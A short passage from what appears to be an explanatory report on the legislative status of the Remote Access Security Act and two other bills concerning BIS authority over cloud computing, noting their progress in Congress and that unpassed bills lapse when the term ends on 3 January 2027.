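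The Remote Access Security Act, which would settle most of the doubt about BIS's power over cloud computing, has gone furthest of the three bills. The House passed it on 12 January, but it had not become law by 18 November. The other two do not appear to have left committee by early December. Any of the three that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it.
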